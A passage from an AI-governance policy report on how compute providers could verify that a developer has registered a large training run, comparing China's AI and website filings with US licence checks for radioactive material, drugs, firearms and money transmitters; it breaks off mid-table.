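China has public lists of AI services and a separate government record of websites. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, keeps the AI lists, but its rules do not require chip suppliers to consult them. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology keeps the website record. Hosting companies must check this record and refuse to put a website online until it appears there, but the record has nothing to do with model training.

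### Four procedures that often share a name

English-language accounts use "algorithm filing" for any of four procedures, which prove different things.

The oldest filing requirement comes from rules that took effect in March 2022, which Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022) translated as *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*. The rules cover software that recommends, ranks, filters or generates what users of an online service see. A company has to file only if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Regulators seem to read this broadly, since later lists of filed algorithms include phone assistants.

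Rules on synthetic media, such as cloned voices and generated faces, extended the filing duty in January 2023. Both the company that offers such a service and the company that supplies its technology must file, according to the law firm Han Kun's 2026 overview of Chinese AI rules. A firm that licenses a voice-cloning model to an app must therefore make its own filing. This is the closest the rules come to covering suppliers, but "technology supplier" here normally means the company behind the model, not the one that rents out the chips.

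The third procedure is for generative AI. Article 17 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) requires a security assessment and refers back to the 2022 rules for the filing. But in practice, regulators have created a separate, more demanding procedure, which Guangzhou's official filing guide calls large-model filing. One product can need both a large-model filing and an algorithm filing, as the lawyers 朱 and 吕 (2026) point out in *企业AI备案了吗？* ("Has your company filed its AI?").

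An app that directly calls a model with a filing goes through the fourth procedure, a lighter registration with the CAC's local office.

| | Algorithm filing | Synthetic-media filing | Generative AI filing | App registration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A service that selects or generates content and could sway the public | The same for synthetic media, including the technology supplier | A generative service for the public in China that could sway opinion | A public app that directly calls a filed model |
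| Authority | CAC, national or provincial | The same | Provincial office, then the national CAC | Local CAC office |
| Main documents | Signed commitment, account of safety duties, self-assessment, text for publication | The same | Launch form, user agreement, privacy policy, data-labelling rules, blocked keywords, test questions, test accounts | Much the same as for generative AI |
| Security assessment | Yes | Yes, for new products that could sway opinion | Yes, as part of the application | Not part of the application |
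| Deadline | 10 working days after the service starts | The same | Before launch, in practice | Before launch, in practice |
| Published number | Filing number | Filing number | Filing number | Launch number |

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed the filing and 955 apps had registered, according to the latest official counts in the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (国家网信办, 2026). The totals at the end of 2025 were 748 and 435, according to *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (MLex, 2026). The CAC announcement gives no total for algorithms or synthetic media. *Another 14 AI Large Models in Third Batch Registered With Regulator* (林, 2024) gives an older figure of about 240 models and other AI projects on the synthetic media list.

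An algorithm filing is an ordinary filing. The authority must issue a number within 30 working days if the papers are complete, and the rules list incomplete papers as the only ground for refusal. Scholars nevertheless dispute the filing's legal nature, as Liu (2025) discusses in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*.

Generative AI filing is much closer to a licence. Under Guangzhou's guide, the provincial office reviews the papers and tests the model, then the national CAC does both again. A company that fails the provincial stage must revise its papers or adjust the model before resubmitting. The filing number therefore shows that officials examined a working service and accepted its filing.

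The filing papers mostly concern what the service tells its users, which fits a regulator whose main job is overseeing online content. A filing number is therefore weak evidence that anyone checked the model for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help an attacker break into a network.

### Why the filings come after training

Under the 2022 rules, a company must file within 10 working days of beginning to provide a service, and the authority then has 30 working days to respond. A filing number can therefore lawfully appear eight weeks after launch.

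Generative AI filing happens earlier, but still too late for a provider to check it before selling compute for a training run. Mok's (2024) summary of Shanghai's *Announcement on Accepting the Record Filing of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* describes a procedure for services that companies are about to offer. Guangzhou's guide requires details of the programming interface and two kinds of test account, one with the company's added content controls and one without. A developer cannot supply these until it has a working model.

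Suppose a Beijing developer rents chips for 90 days from 1 January 2027 to train a new model. The run ends on 31 March, and the developer applies for its filing number the next day. Filing in Beijing takes about two months on average, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026), so the developer might have its number in early June. The compute provider will have supplied the chips five months before that, and other customers may already be using them.

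Some developers never have to file, because Article 2 of the Interim Measures excludes organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. The April 2023 draft had no such clear exclusion. In a July 2023 commentary on the final text, Han Kun attributed the change to public comments and expected it to lighten the burden on model development considerably. 朱 and 吕 add that a tool open only to a company's own staff generally falls outside the rules.

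A Chinese company could therefore train a very large model and use it only for its own research without filing with the CAC, while a start-up that puts a small chatbot online would have to file. The Interim Measures set no compute threshold. They mention compute only in Article 6, which encourages companies to share it and use it efficiently.

The measures require a company that offers a public service to have trained its model on lawfully obtained data. Inspectors can demand an explanation of the data's sources, scale and types, how workers labelled it, and how the algorithm works. They can also require technical support, which might conceivably include computing records. But this power concerns services, so inspections would normally take place after the model had been trained.

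Legal changes in 2026 have not introduced a duty to file before training. An amended Cybersecurity Law with new provisions on AI took effect on 1 January, as noted in the October 2025 AI monthly from the law firm Merits & Tree. These provisions set general policy and do not require such a filing. New measures on AI services that imitate human companions followed in July. Their safety requirements cover deployment, operation, upgrades and termination, according to GMT8 Press' *Personified interactive service providers are not allowed to provide user interaction data* (2026). One companion service was among the 133 services that completed generative AI filing in September and October.

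China may adopt a more general AI law. Its economic planning agency wants to speed up the drafting, according to Merits & Tree's July 2026 issue. Such a law could add a duty that applies to training itself, and the filing system would be an obvious place for it because companies already know that system.

### What an outsider can verify

The lists are public. For generative AI, they show the model's name, the company that filed, its location and the filing number, according to DataGuidance's *China*, a note on the lists' first release in April 2024. Companies must also display the model's name and filing number prominently in the product or on its details page.

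Filings became easier to search on 9 November 2026, when the CAC announced a single filing system for generative AI, algorithms, synthetic media and blockchain services, and closed the two older systems for algorithms and blockchain. The technology news site IT之家 reported that users can search the new system by company name, filing name or number.

To check a customer's filing number, a compute provider would copy it from the product, look it up, and compare the company on the record with the legal name on the contract. If the names differed, the provider would need corporate records to see whether one company owns the other. It would then compare the service on the record with the one the customer described.

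The filing number itself can help a little with checking a customer's registration. The video site Youku lists separate numbers for its search and recommendation algorithms in its public notice on algorithms. Both begin with the same 13 digits, the first six of which are the official code for Beijing's Haidian district. The next seven probably identify the company. If so, a customer's algorithm numbers should all begin with the same digits, and the hosting company could ask about any that don't.

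A genuine filing number can also belong to another company. The rules allow an app built on another company's model to display that model's name and filing number. A salesperson could mistake this for proof that the customer had filed its own model, when the customer had only connected to someone else's.

Apple's filings illustrate what a filing number covers. In July 2026, 网信北京's *关于发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告* (2026) listed Apple Intelligence among seven services that run on phones. In November, Apple completed a filing to add tablets and laptops, according to a headline shown beside *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* on the business news site 第一财经 (2026). The November filing covered the service on new devices, whether or not Apple had trained anything new for them.

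The reverse is probably more common: a company retrains its model and keeps the number. In September and October 2026, the CAC recorded a change to only one filing, although about 1,100 services were already on the list. AI companies release new versions far more often than that. Some may file a new version as a new service, but many numbers probably cover a series of models.

A compute provider cannot tell from the filing number which training run produced the model. The public entry does not include the amount of compute, the dates, the type and location of the chips, or the supplier. It also does not show whether the company trained the model from scratch or adapted an open one.

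Companies that adapt an existing model do not always know whether they need a filing. According to 朱 and 吕, ordinary prompting, or connecting a model to a company's own documents, usually does not change the model's status. Substantial retraining can create a separate model that needs its own filing, but no public rule defines how much retraining is substantial. 朱 and 吕 suggest looking at whether the weights have changed, whether the model can do materially different things, and who controls it. A compute provider could not judge any of these from an order for chips. The EU's one-third rule for adapted models is crude, but a developer can calculate whether it applies.

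### How regulators and app stores enforce the AI filings

The fines for filing violations are small. Under the 2022 rules, a company that fails to file is first given a warning and a deadline. If it refuses to comply or the case is serious, it faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,400 to $14,000) and a temporary ban on updating its content. If a company used false papers to obtain its filing, the authority cancels the filing and, in serious cases, imposes a fine in the same range. Under the Interim Measures, regulators can suspend a service, which would hurt a popular one much more than a fine.

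Regulators look for missing filings. In April 2026 the CAC began a national campaign against misuse of AI, and its first stage made failure to file or register a priority. In that stage, officials took action against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products. This figure covers every kind of violation, so the number with missing filings must be lower. 朱 and 吕 describe a company that added a question-answering feature to its product and assumed that its model supplier's filing was enough. Inspectors disagreed and made the company correct this.

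The lighter route for apps also gives companies a reason to check their suppliers, because an app qualifies for registration only if the model it calls has a filing. McKernon and colleagues recommended a similar check in their design for model registries, which would require users of frontier models to verify that those models are registered. In China, this incentive begins when a model is finished and other companies want to build on it.

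App stores can apply such checks more abruptly. On 31 July 2023, about two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect, a leading app store announced the removal of nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT-related services, according to Han Kun's August 2023 analysis of the filing rules. Press reports identified the store as Apple's. Its notice told developers that they lacked the licences to operate in China, including one from the industry ministry, but it did not name that licence and advised them to consult a professional. The case is good evidence that a large intermediary will drop many customers at once when it fears the regulator, and it shows that those customers may get little help in fixing the problem.

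### How hosting companies check website filings

The older check concerns a website's *ICP filing*, named after "internet content provider". The CAC's own site, for example, shows its filing number, 京ICP备14042428号, at the foot of the page, with a link to the industry ministry's lookup page, where anyone can find out who operates the site.

Rules from 2005 require the operator of a non-commercial website to file before going online, and forbid hosting and network access providers from serving a site that has not filed. Commercial sites may also need a licence. In July 2023 the ministry extended the filing duty to apps. New apps had to file from September 2023 and existing ones by the end of March 2024. Hosts, app stores and phone makers may not serve or distribute an app that has not filed.

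The host does more than look at a certificate, because the customer files through it. As of 2025, the steps at Alibaba Cloud, China's largest cloud company, were roughly these:

1. The customer rents a server in mainland China for at least three months and receives a code that ties the filing to that server.
2. The customer enters its company details, the domain name, the purpose of the site and the identity of the person responsible, who also passes a face check by phone.
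3. Alibaba Cloud compares the documents with the form, usually within a day or two, and sends back anything that does not match.
4. Alibaba Cloud forwards the application to the provincial communications authority. The customer confirms its phone number with a code sent by text message.
5. The authority has 20 working days to decide. If it accepts the application, it issues a number and adds the site to the public record.
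6. The customer displays the number on the site, linked to the ministry's lookup page.

Alibaba Cloud blocks access to the domain on its mainland servers until the filing number is issued. If the customer filed through a different host, it has to add Alibaba Cloud to the existing record before the site can run there, so the record links the site to each company that hosts it.

The customer pays for the server before filing and can use it in the meantime for other work, such as training a model. The block applies only to public visits to a website, so a customer that rents 10,000 chips and never opens a site on them has nothing to file with the ministry.

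### Penalties, borrowed filings and foreign servers

Under the 2005 rules, an unfiled website and its host each face a fine of 10,000 yuan, which is a small sum for a large cloud company. Under the 2022 anti-fraud law, an app store that fails to verify who is behind an app can be fined up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000) and, in the worst cases, lose its business licence. Hosts also need telecoms licences from the ministry, which is probably a stronger reason to follow the rules than any fine.

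The check has well-known weaknesses. Sellers in China advertise domain names that already have a filing, so a buyer can run a new site under an old filing. The ministry responded in 2017 by telling hosts to confirm that a domain belongs to the company using it, or to that company's owners or senior managers. A filing can also remain after its website is gone. Hosts periodically look for filed domains that no longer point to their servers and withdraw from those filings.

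These problems come from a gap between the record and what is running. The authority approved a company, a domain and a stated purpose, but the owner can change the site's content the next day. A training run would have the same gap, and it would be harder to notice because nobody can look at a training run the way they can open a website.

A website owner can also avoid the filing lawfully by renting a server in Hong Kong or abroad, including from Alibaba Cloud. The site may then load slowly in mainland China, or the authorities may block it. Similarly, Article 20 of the Interim Measures lets the CAC tell Chinese companies to take technical measures against foreign generative AI services that break the rules. Such measures work because these services need users in China. They would do little to stop a Chinese developer from training abroad, since it only needs to bring back the finished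 weights.

### The five questions

| Question | Algorithm or synthetic-media filing | Generative AI filing | App registration | Website or app filing with the ministry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it exist before training starts? | No, the service comes first | No, officials test a working model | No | It has no connection with training, but must exist before the site or app goes online |
| Does it name a company, a model or a run? | A company and an algorithm | A company and a model or service | An app or function | A company and its domain or app |
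| Can an outsider see it? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can it lapse or be withdrawn? | The authority can cancel it, and the company must cancel it when the service ends | Much the same, because Article 17 refers to the same rules | It has no stated expiry date | The authority can cancel it, and a host can withdraw from the record |
| Is the developer legally bound to have it? | Only for a service that could sway the public | Only for such a service offered to the public in China | Only for a public app that calls a filed model | Only for a site or app that operates in mainland China |

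The AI filings are easy for a compute provider to see, unlike the American and European notices, but they come too late to check before a training run. A Chinese provider could still ask for the filing numbers of a customer's earlier models, as with approvals under the MONITOR Act, but a new company would lawfully have none.

### What would carry over to training compute

The website filing is the better model for a registration check, although it has nothing to do with AI, mainly because the host does not have to trust a document from the customer. The host forwards the application to the regulator, and the result appears in a record that the regulator controls.

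A government could copy this procedure for large training runs. A developer would describe a planned run to its compute provider, including the estimated compute and the dates. The provider would check the developer's identity and forward the description to the regulator, which would return a number for the run. The provider would wait for that number to appear in the regulator's system before switching on the full cluster, much as Alibaba Cloud does before opening a website.

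The rule about adding a second host could be even more useful. In the earlier example, a developer split pre-training and reinforcement learning between two providers, so that neither order reached 10^25 FLOP. If the second provider had to be added to the first provider's record before supplying chips, the regulator could add up the two amounts. But this would work only if developers had to file before reaching the threshold, since the first order alone would not trigger a filing.

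Automatic blocking would be harder to transfer to compute providers. A host can see which domain a visitor is trying to reach, so it can block an unfiled site. A training run has no equivalent label, so a compute provider would still depend on the customer's declaration.

Anyone who visits a Chinese website can look for its filing number at the bottom of the page and report a missing one, but only the developer and its suppliers are in a position to notice an unfiled training run. A regulator would also need its own way to find such runs.

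China's ministry keeps records of millions of websites, so it should be able to handle the volume of large training orders. The wait of twenty working days, or four weeks, is a bigger problem, because it is more than twice as long as 100,000 Blackwells need for 10^26 operations. Leaving those chips idle for that long would cost about $200 million, at an assumed price of $3 an hour each. To avoid this, the developer would have to file when it booked the chips, months before delivery, and amend the filing as its plans became clearer.

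## How sellers in other industries check a buyer's licence

American law already requires some private suppliers to confirm a customer's licence or registration before doing business with them. A company that sells radioactive material must check the buyer's licence, and a gun maker must check the licence of any dealer it supplies. Drug distributors must confirm that a pharmacy has a federal registration, and banks must do the same for money-transfer businesses. McKernon and colleagues cite bank identity checks and pharmacies' checks on prescribers as precedents for AI registries. These checks have a mixed record, and the evidence is best for radioactive material because government investigators have repeatedly tried to cheat that system.

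### The rules for radioactive material

Hospitals use radioactive material to treat cancer, and builders use it in gauges that measure moisture. Anyone who uses more than a very small amount needs a licence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has about 2,700 licences in force, and the 40 states that have taken over licensing from it regulate about 20,000 more licensees, according to NRC (2026). A buyer's licence may therefore come from any of 41 regulators.

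Before most sales to a licensed buyer, the seller must verify that the licence covers the type, form and quantity of the material. eCFR's *Transfer of byproduct material*, the official online text of the rule known as 10 CFR 30.41, lists five acceptable methods:

1. Read a current copy of the buyer's licence or registration certificate.
2. Obtain a written statement from the buyer that gives the licence number, the issuing agency and the expiry date.
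3. In an emergency, accept the same statement by word of mouth and get it in writing within 10 days.
4. Use a reporting service that compiles official licensing records.
5. Ask the NRC or the state agency, if the other methods are not readily available or the seller wants to check their results.

A seller can fully comply with this rule without contacting anyone but the buyer. NRC officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, that many sellers simply keep a copy of the licence (*Nuclear Security*, 2016). The list of methods has not changed since 1978.

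Larger amounts of radioactive material come under a stricter rule. The International Atomic Energy Agency sorts the material into five categories by danger. Category 3 starts at the smallest amount that could cause permanent injury, category 2 at ten times that amount, and category 1 at a thousand times. For categories 1 and 2, NRC's *Additional requirements for transfer of category 1 and category 2 quantities* (2013) requires the seller to check the buyer's licence through the NRC's online License Verification System or with the authority that issued it. For category 1, the seller must also confirm the delivery address. In an emergency, if the system is down and nobody at the authority answers, the seller may accept a written statement from the buyer but must confirm the statement by the end of the next business day.

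The stricter rule exempts transfers within one organisation. If lawmakers copied that exemption for compute, Google and Meta could train models in their own data centres without any check.

The online system uses a database of licences and another that tracks category 1 and 2 sources. Companies must report each transfer to the tracking database by the end of the next business day. A seller can confirm that a licence is valid, that it covers the material, and that the buyer's current stock is within its limit. But the system does not check whether the new order would take the buyer over that limit. If a buyer may hold 100 curies (a unit of radioactivity), already has 70 and orders 50, the system would apparently raise no alarm, although the delivery would bring the total to 120. NRC officials told GAO that licences are too complex for full automation.

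### Undercover purchases from 2007 to 2022

*Nuclear Security* (Kutz, Aloise and Cooney, 2007), testimony to a Senate subcommittee, describes how GAO investigators set up a company that existed only on paper. The NRC mailed the company a genuine licence about four weeks after it applied. The investigators altered the licence to remove its quantity limit and faxed it to two suppliers of machines that contain radioactive material. Both agreed to sell, and one offered twice as many machines as the investigators had requested, with a volume discount. The combined orders would have contained enough radioactive material to reach category 3.

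One of the suppliers said it did not check licences with the NRC. It compared each order with the maximum on the customer's licence, as a careful seller should, but this customer had changed the maximum.

The investigators also applied for a licence in a state that runs its own programme, but withdrew when the examiner said she would visit their office. The NRC briefly suspended its licensing and tightened its screening. NRC (2007) said the risk from these materials was small but promised that every new applicant would get a visit or have to appear in person. These changes made a licence harder to get but did nothing to stop a buyer from altering one.

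In the next test, GAO rented empty premises for three fictitious companies. Two regulators refused a licence after visiting the premises. The third issued one at the end of its visit, although the investigators had done nothing to make the premises look like a business. White (2016), an NRC health physicist, pointed out on the agency's blog that only one of GAO's three attempts had succeeded.

However, the investigators needed only one licence. They used it to get a signed commitment from one vendor, then altered it and got a second vendor to agree to a sale. Each order was in category 3, so neither vendor had to contact a regulator. Together, the orders reached category 2, which would have required that contact. Splitting a training run between compute providers would exploit the same weakness.

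In earlier tests, GAO investigators had applied for a licence. For *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022), they forged one and sent copies to two American vendors, who took payment and shipped category 3 material. The investigators refused the deliveries, and the material went back. They did not try to buy category 1 or 2 material, because sellers of that material would have had to verify the licence with the regulator or its system. So the tests show that the weaker check for category 3 material fails, but they did not test the stricter one directly.

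The best evidence for asking the regulator is a single case. The investigators sent all three sellers a forged licence, and the only one to discover the forgery was the one that contacted the regulator, a foreign vendor. The investigators were about to buy from it when it contacted the state agency named on the licence, which recognised the forgery and called the FBI. American rules did not require the vendor to ask, and it lost a sale by doing so.

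### Why the weaker check is still in place

In December 2022, NRC staff proposed a rule that would have made sellers of category 3 material use the online system or contact the issuing authority. A notice in the Federal Register (2024) ended the effort because the commissioners could not reach a decision, having split two to two with one seat empty, according to GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2024). In 2009, the commission had also split two to two on whether to track category 3 sources nationally.

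The NRC and GAO disagree mainly about what counts as harm. The NRC looks at deaths and direct injuries from radiation, which would probably be few if someone spread category 3 material with explosives. GAO also counts evacuation, clean-up and lost business, and cites estimates by Sandia National Laboratories that such an attack could cost $24 billion to $30 billion. In 2017, NRC staff concluded that the risk did not justify even the cost of central tracking, which they put at about $11 million to set up and $1.7 million a year, in 2023 prices. At the lower damage estimate, tracking would justify its annual cost if it reduced the yearly chance of an attack by about 1 in 14,000. The NRC considers an attack unlikely, and nobody has good data on how much tracking would help.

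The NRC also feared harming lawful users. In 2022, it declined to impose emergency rules because they might have "unintended impacts to important and safe medical, academic, and industrial uses", as the American Nuclear Society's *NRC and GAO seem to clash on urgency of “dirty bomb” danger* reports. This is a reasonable objection to a rule that takes effect immediately, but it is less convincing against requiring a phone call before a sale, provided someone is available to answer. The national database was also incomplete. By 2024, only 13 of the 39 states then running their own programmes kept their category 3 licences in it, so in many cases a seller could not have used the online system.

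GAO reported that, as of March 2026, the NRC had taken no further action on category 3 checks. The NRC had also postponed tests of QR codes and digital tokens that would make its documents harder to forge, and expected to finish the tests in early 2027.

The NRC has been rewriting its rules to reduce the burden on industry. In April, its *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2* (2026) proposed changes to the security rules for the most dangerous amounts of radioactive material. In May, the NRC proposed letting companies hold portable gauges without applying for an individual licence if they submit a registration, a fee and a certification that they understand the rules. A seller would then be confirming that such a buyer had registered, but no regulator would have judged the buyer's application.

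### Controlled drugs

Pharmacies, hospitals and wholesalers need a registration from the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) to handle controlled drugs such as opioid painkillers. If a distributor does not know whether a customer is registered, it must make a "good faith inquiry" with the DEA or the state agency before supplying the drugs. A copy of the registration from the customer is not enough, so this part of the check is stronger than the one for category 3 material.

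Checking pharmacies' registrations did little to stop the oversupply of opioids, because many of the pharmacies involved had valid ones. A registration shows which classes of drugs a pharmacy may handle but does not limit the amount. Congressional investigators found that between 2006 and 2016, distributors sent 20.8 million opioid pills to two pharmacies in Williamson, a West Virginia town of about 3,000 people, or roughly 7,000 pills per resident.

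A separate rule, meant to address quantity, requires distributors to run a system that detects suspicious orders and to report those orders to the DEA. The regulation describes suspicious orders as those that are unusual in size or frequency or that depart substantially from the normal pattern. It sets no numerical threshold, so each distributor had to decide which of its own paying customers' orders were suspicious. According to the Justice Department, a Colorado warehouse of McKesson, one of the largest distributors, processed more than 1.6 million orders for controlled drugs between 2008 and 2013 and reported 16 of them as suspicious.

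In 2017, McKesson paid $150 million and agreed to suspend controlled-drug sales from several warehouses. It had paid $13.25 million in 2008 to settle similar claims. McKesson and two other large distributors later agreed to pay up to $21 billion to states and local governments, without admitting wrongdoing. These penalties were serious, but they came years after the distributors had sold the pills.

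The DEA had information that could have helped, because distributors reported their opioid sales to it. The agency could add up what each pharmacy received from all of them, while each distributor saw only its own share. A 2018 law required the DEA to tell distributors how many others supplied a customer and how much that customer received in total, without naming them. This is close to what Seferis and Fist propose for compute, and it shows that a regulator can pool sales figures without revealing one supplier's business to another.

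### Firearms

When one licensed gun business sells to another, the seller must verify the buyer's identity and licence. Federal rules require the seller to get a copy of the licence, certified by the buyer's signature, and to make any other checks it considers necessary. The buyer does not have to send a new copy for each order while the licence is current.

The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives also runs a free online lookup called FFL eZ Check. The seller enters the first three and last five digits of the licence number. If the licence is valid, the site shows the licence holder's name, any trade name, the addresses and the expiry date, which the seller can compare with the copy of the licence.

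A seller can use the lookup to catch an invented number or a changed address, but a criminal could still copy a genuine licence and order in the dealer's name. A careful seller therefore ships to the address in the official record. A compute provider could similarly confirm a large order through the contact details in the regulator's record instead of those in the customer's email.

A gun dealer's licence does not limit how many guns the dealer may buy, so the seller cannot use the lookup to judge whether an order is unusually large. The check is still quick and cheap, and it is probably the closest existing precedent for a compute provider that wants to use New York's list of AI developers.

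### Money transmitters

Businesses that send money for customers must register with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. They must do so within 180 days of being established and renew every two years. FinCEN publishes a searchable list, but warns that it does not verify what businesses submit and that a listing is not a certificate of legitimacy.

Guidance from FinCEN and the federal banking agencies in 2005 said that, before opening an account for a money services business, a bank should at a minimum identify the customer, confirm its FinCEN registration and any state licence, find out whether it acts as an agent for another company, and assess the risk of money laundering. Looking up the registration takes minutes, but assessing the risk and then monitoring the account is expensive, and a bank that gets it wrong can face a large fine.

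Many banks responded by dropping these customers. For a March 2018 study of payments to fragile countries, GAO interviewed 12 money transmitters. All had lost some banking relationships in the previous ten years, and 9 had turned to channels outside the banking system, such as couriers carrying cash. Several banks said they had closed accounts because of the cost of the checks they thought they needed to avoid fines.

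Somalia was the clearest example. In February 2015, Merchants Bank of California, which handled most money transfers from the United States to Somalia, closed the accounts of money-transfer businesses after its regulator ordered it to improve its controls. Twelve interviews are too few to show how common such closures were across the country, but they do show that the policy can be self-defeating, since cash carried by courier is harder to trace than a bank transfer.

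The registration lookup was probably a small part of the problem. Banks were mostly reacting to an open-ended duty to judge what customers might do, along with heavy penalties and small profits from each account. Supervisors had told banks they did not have to act as regulators of money transmitters, but banks still faced fines.

### What made the checks work or fail

| Check | Where the seller gets its information | Does the record limit the quantity? | What the seller must judge |
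|---|---|---|---|
| Radioactive material, categories 1 and 2 | The regulator or its database | Yes | Little beyond whether the order fits the licence |
| Radioactive material, category 3 | Often a copy from the buyer | Yes, but a buyer can alter the copy | Whether the copy looks genuine |
| Controlled drugs | The DEA or a state agency | No | Whether an order is suspicious |
| Firearms between dealers | A copy from the buyer, with an optional online lookup | No | Whether the copy needs further checking |
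| Money transmitters | A public list and the customer's papers | No | The risk of money laundering |

Having a current official source to check made the most visible difference in the undercover tests. A compute provider could use New York's list for this, but in the EU it would probably have to rely on the customer's copy of its notice, as many sellers of category 3 material do. With China's website check, the provider doesn't have to rely on the customer's copy.

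The source also has to contain a number the seller can compare with the order. A distributor could correctly confirm a pharmacy's registration and still send it millions of pills. Likewise, a compute provider could find a developer on New York's list and supply ten times the compute the developer had disclosed. The estimated compute in an EU notice would be more useful, especially if the regulator confirmed the figure and kept a running total across providers.

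The duty works best when sellers can tell whether they have met it. The rule for category 1 and 2 material specifies the system to use, the facts to confirm and how long to keep the record (three years). A compute rule could be just as specific by stating the size of order that triggers the check and the record that satisfies it. If it required providers to refuse "risky" developers, they would have to guess what the regulator wanted, much as banks did.

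Penalties matter too, but their effect depends on how much the customer is worth to the seller. Distributors had reasons to overlook warning signs in large pharmacy orders because those orders were profitable. Banks earned little from small money transmitters, so they had reasons to drop even lawful ones. A compute provider could likewise be too lenient with a developer that spends billions of dollars and too strict with a start-up whose papers take a week to sort out.

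Regulators also have more power over these sellers than over a cloud company. Sellers of radioactive material, drugs and guns need their own licence or registration, and banks need a charter. A regulator can threaten to take these away, and losing one would usually hurt the seller more than a fine. Cloud companies don't need comparable permission to rent out AI chips in the United States, so a compute rule would need its own penalties, unless lawmakers adopted Microsoft's 2023 proposal to license data centres.

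### Where compute differs

A seller of radioactive material loses control of it on delivery, so the seller has to do nearly all of its checks beforehand. A compute provider supplies a service hour by hour, so it can check the customer's status again during a run and stop the service at any time.

This makes it safer to start before the check is complete. Suppose a provider adopted the NRC's emergency rule and switched on 100,000 Blackwells while it waited for confirmation, due by the end of the next business day. In one day, the cluster could complete about 9% of a 10^26 FLOP run. But if the customer started on a Friday evening and the regulator replied on Monday evening, the run would be about a quarter complete and well past the EU's threshold.

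The provider could instead switch on a tenth of the cluster. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 Blackwells would take about 12 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, which should be long enough for a regulator to answer a simple question. At the $3 per chip-hour assumed earlier, the 90,000 idle chips would cost about $6.5 million a day, so both companies would have a strong reason to sort out the paperwork before delivery.

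Developers regularly save copies of a model as it trains, so if a provider paused a run over a false alarm, the developer would lose time but little work. A developer that had already downloaded a copy could also continue the run with another provider, and the provider that stopped the run could not get the copy back.

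## Ways to confirm a registration

A compute provider could rely on five kinds of proof that a developer has registered, listed in the table from weakest to strongest. None of the AI regulators described so far is known to offer the two strongest.

| Proof | What the provider receives | How it can mislead | What it discloses | What the regulator must build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The customer's statement | A signed sentence or contract clause | The customer can lie or misread the law | Only what the customer tells this provider | Nothing |
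| A copy of the submission or receipt | A document, perhaps with a date and a compute estimate | The customer can forge it, or show one for another model; the copy stays the same if the regulator withdraws the registration | Everything in the document, which may be more than the provider needs | A receipt with a reference number |
| A public list | An official entry | The entry may be old or concern an earlier model | Every entry, to everyone | A list, and staff to keep it current |
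| A direct query | The regulator's answer about a named developer, model or run | The answer may be out of date a week later | The status to the provider, and the existence of the order to the regulator | A service that checks who is asking, and legal authority to answer |
| A signed digital credential | A file that software can check | The regulator may have withdrawn it since signing it | The fields that the developer shows | Signing keys, software to issue credentials, and a way to cancel them |

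The customer's statement is weak evidence, but it puts a named manager on record. McKernon and colleagues expect large buyers to get such assurances from developers through the "representations and warranties" already in many commercial contracts. Even in a much better system, providers would need statements for runs that are too small to report, because regulators don't normally issue certificates for them.

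A copy of a receipt adds little if the provider can't check it with the regulator, as the sales of radioactive material to buyers with forged licences showed. A public list means the provider doesn't have to rely on the customer's paperwork, but it still has to judge whether the entry covers this order. The EU's list, for example, would name models rather than training runs.

A regulator that answers direct queries can confirm even a confidential entry. The provider should look up the regulator's contact details itself, because a customer who forges a receipt can also supply a false phone number. A query also alerts the regulator to a very large order even if no registration exists, which the other four kinds of proof would not normally do.

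The last two are closer in strength than the order suggests. If a provider checks a credential only when the customer signs the contract, it has weaker evidence than if it had phoned the regulator that morning. I rank the credential higher

 because software can check it in seconds at any hour, and can repeat the status check every day of the run.

### McKernon and colleagues' registry

The registry that McKernon and colleagues designed combines a public search with a certificate. Anyone could search for a model and learn whether its developer had registered it. Approved officials would keep the rest of the registry's contents confidential, including each model's size, training compute, data, security and test results.

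Each model would have a unique identifier. Developers would receive a digital certificate and a symbol to show in their products. The certificate would be similar to those behind the padlock in a web browser, which a trusted authority issues to a website and the browser checks for the visitor.

Businesses that use a model above the registry's thresholds would have to verify that it is registered, and could be fined if they didn't. McKernon and colleagues expect this duty to work best between businesses, because a phone maker or search engine company that faces a fine will demand a guarantee from the developer. They see little point in prosecuting every member of the public who uses a chatbot. The duty could start 6 to 12 months after the registry opens, to give businesses time to learn about it.

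Developers would register a model before releasing it to the public, rather than before training it. One reason is that early in development they cannot accurately report test results or the compute that later fine-tuning will use. Another is that they experiment with many models that they never release. McKernon and colleagues recognise that a model can cause harm before release, and in the long term they want governments to gain insight into models during development. American regulators already require earlier registration in some other fields. For example, pesticide makers register a product before manufacturing it.

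Neither reason is a strong objection to registering large training runs. The provider doesn't need test results, and the developer can give an upper limit on compute instead of a final figure. A high threshold also excludes most experiments. At the $3 per chip-hour assumed earlier, 10^26 FLOP on Blackwells costs about $83 million, so few companies will casually do many such runs.

For a check before training, developers would have to register when they plan to use a certain amount of compute, and the compute provider, rather than the model's users, would have to verify the registration. The rule on model families would also have to change. McKernon and colleagues would let a developer add a new version to a registered family by reporting only its name, unless it exceeded the family's most capable version by a margin such as 20%. If the largest model in a family took 10^26 FLOP to train, a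 developer could train another with 1.15 × 10^26 FLOP and report little more than its name. This saves paperwork at release, but a compute provider needs a separate entry for each large run.

Their design also has developers confirm or update their entries twice a year. That is too slow for runs that can finish within days, so a developer would instead have to update its entry before changing the run.

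### A minimal record

A compute provider needs far less information than that registry would hold, and six fields are probably enough. The example uses an invented developer, Alder AI.

| Field | Example | What the provider compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Legal entity | Alder AI Inc., with its company identifier | The customer named in the contract |
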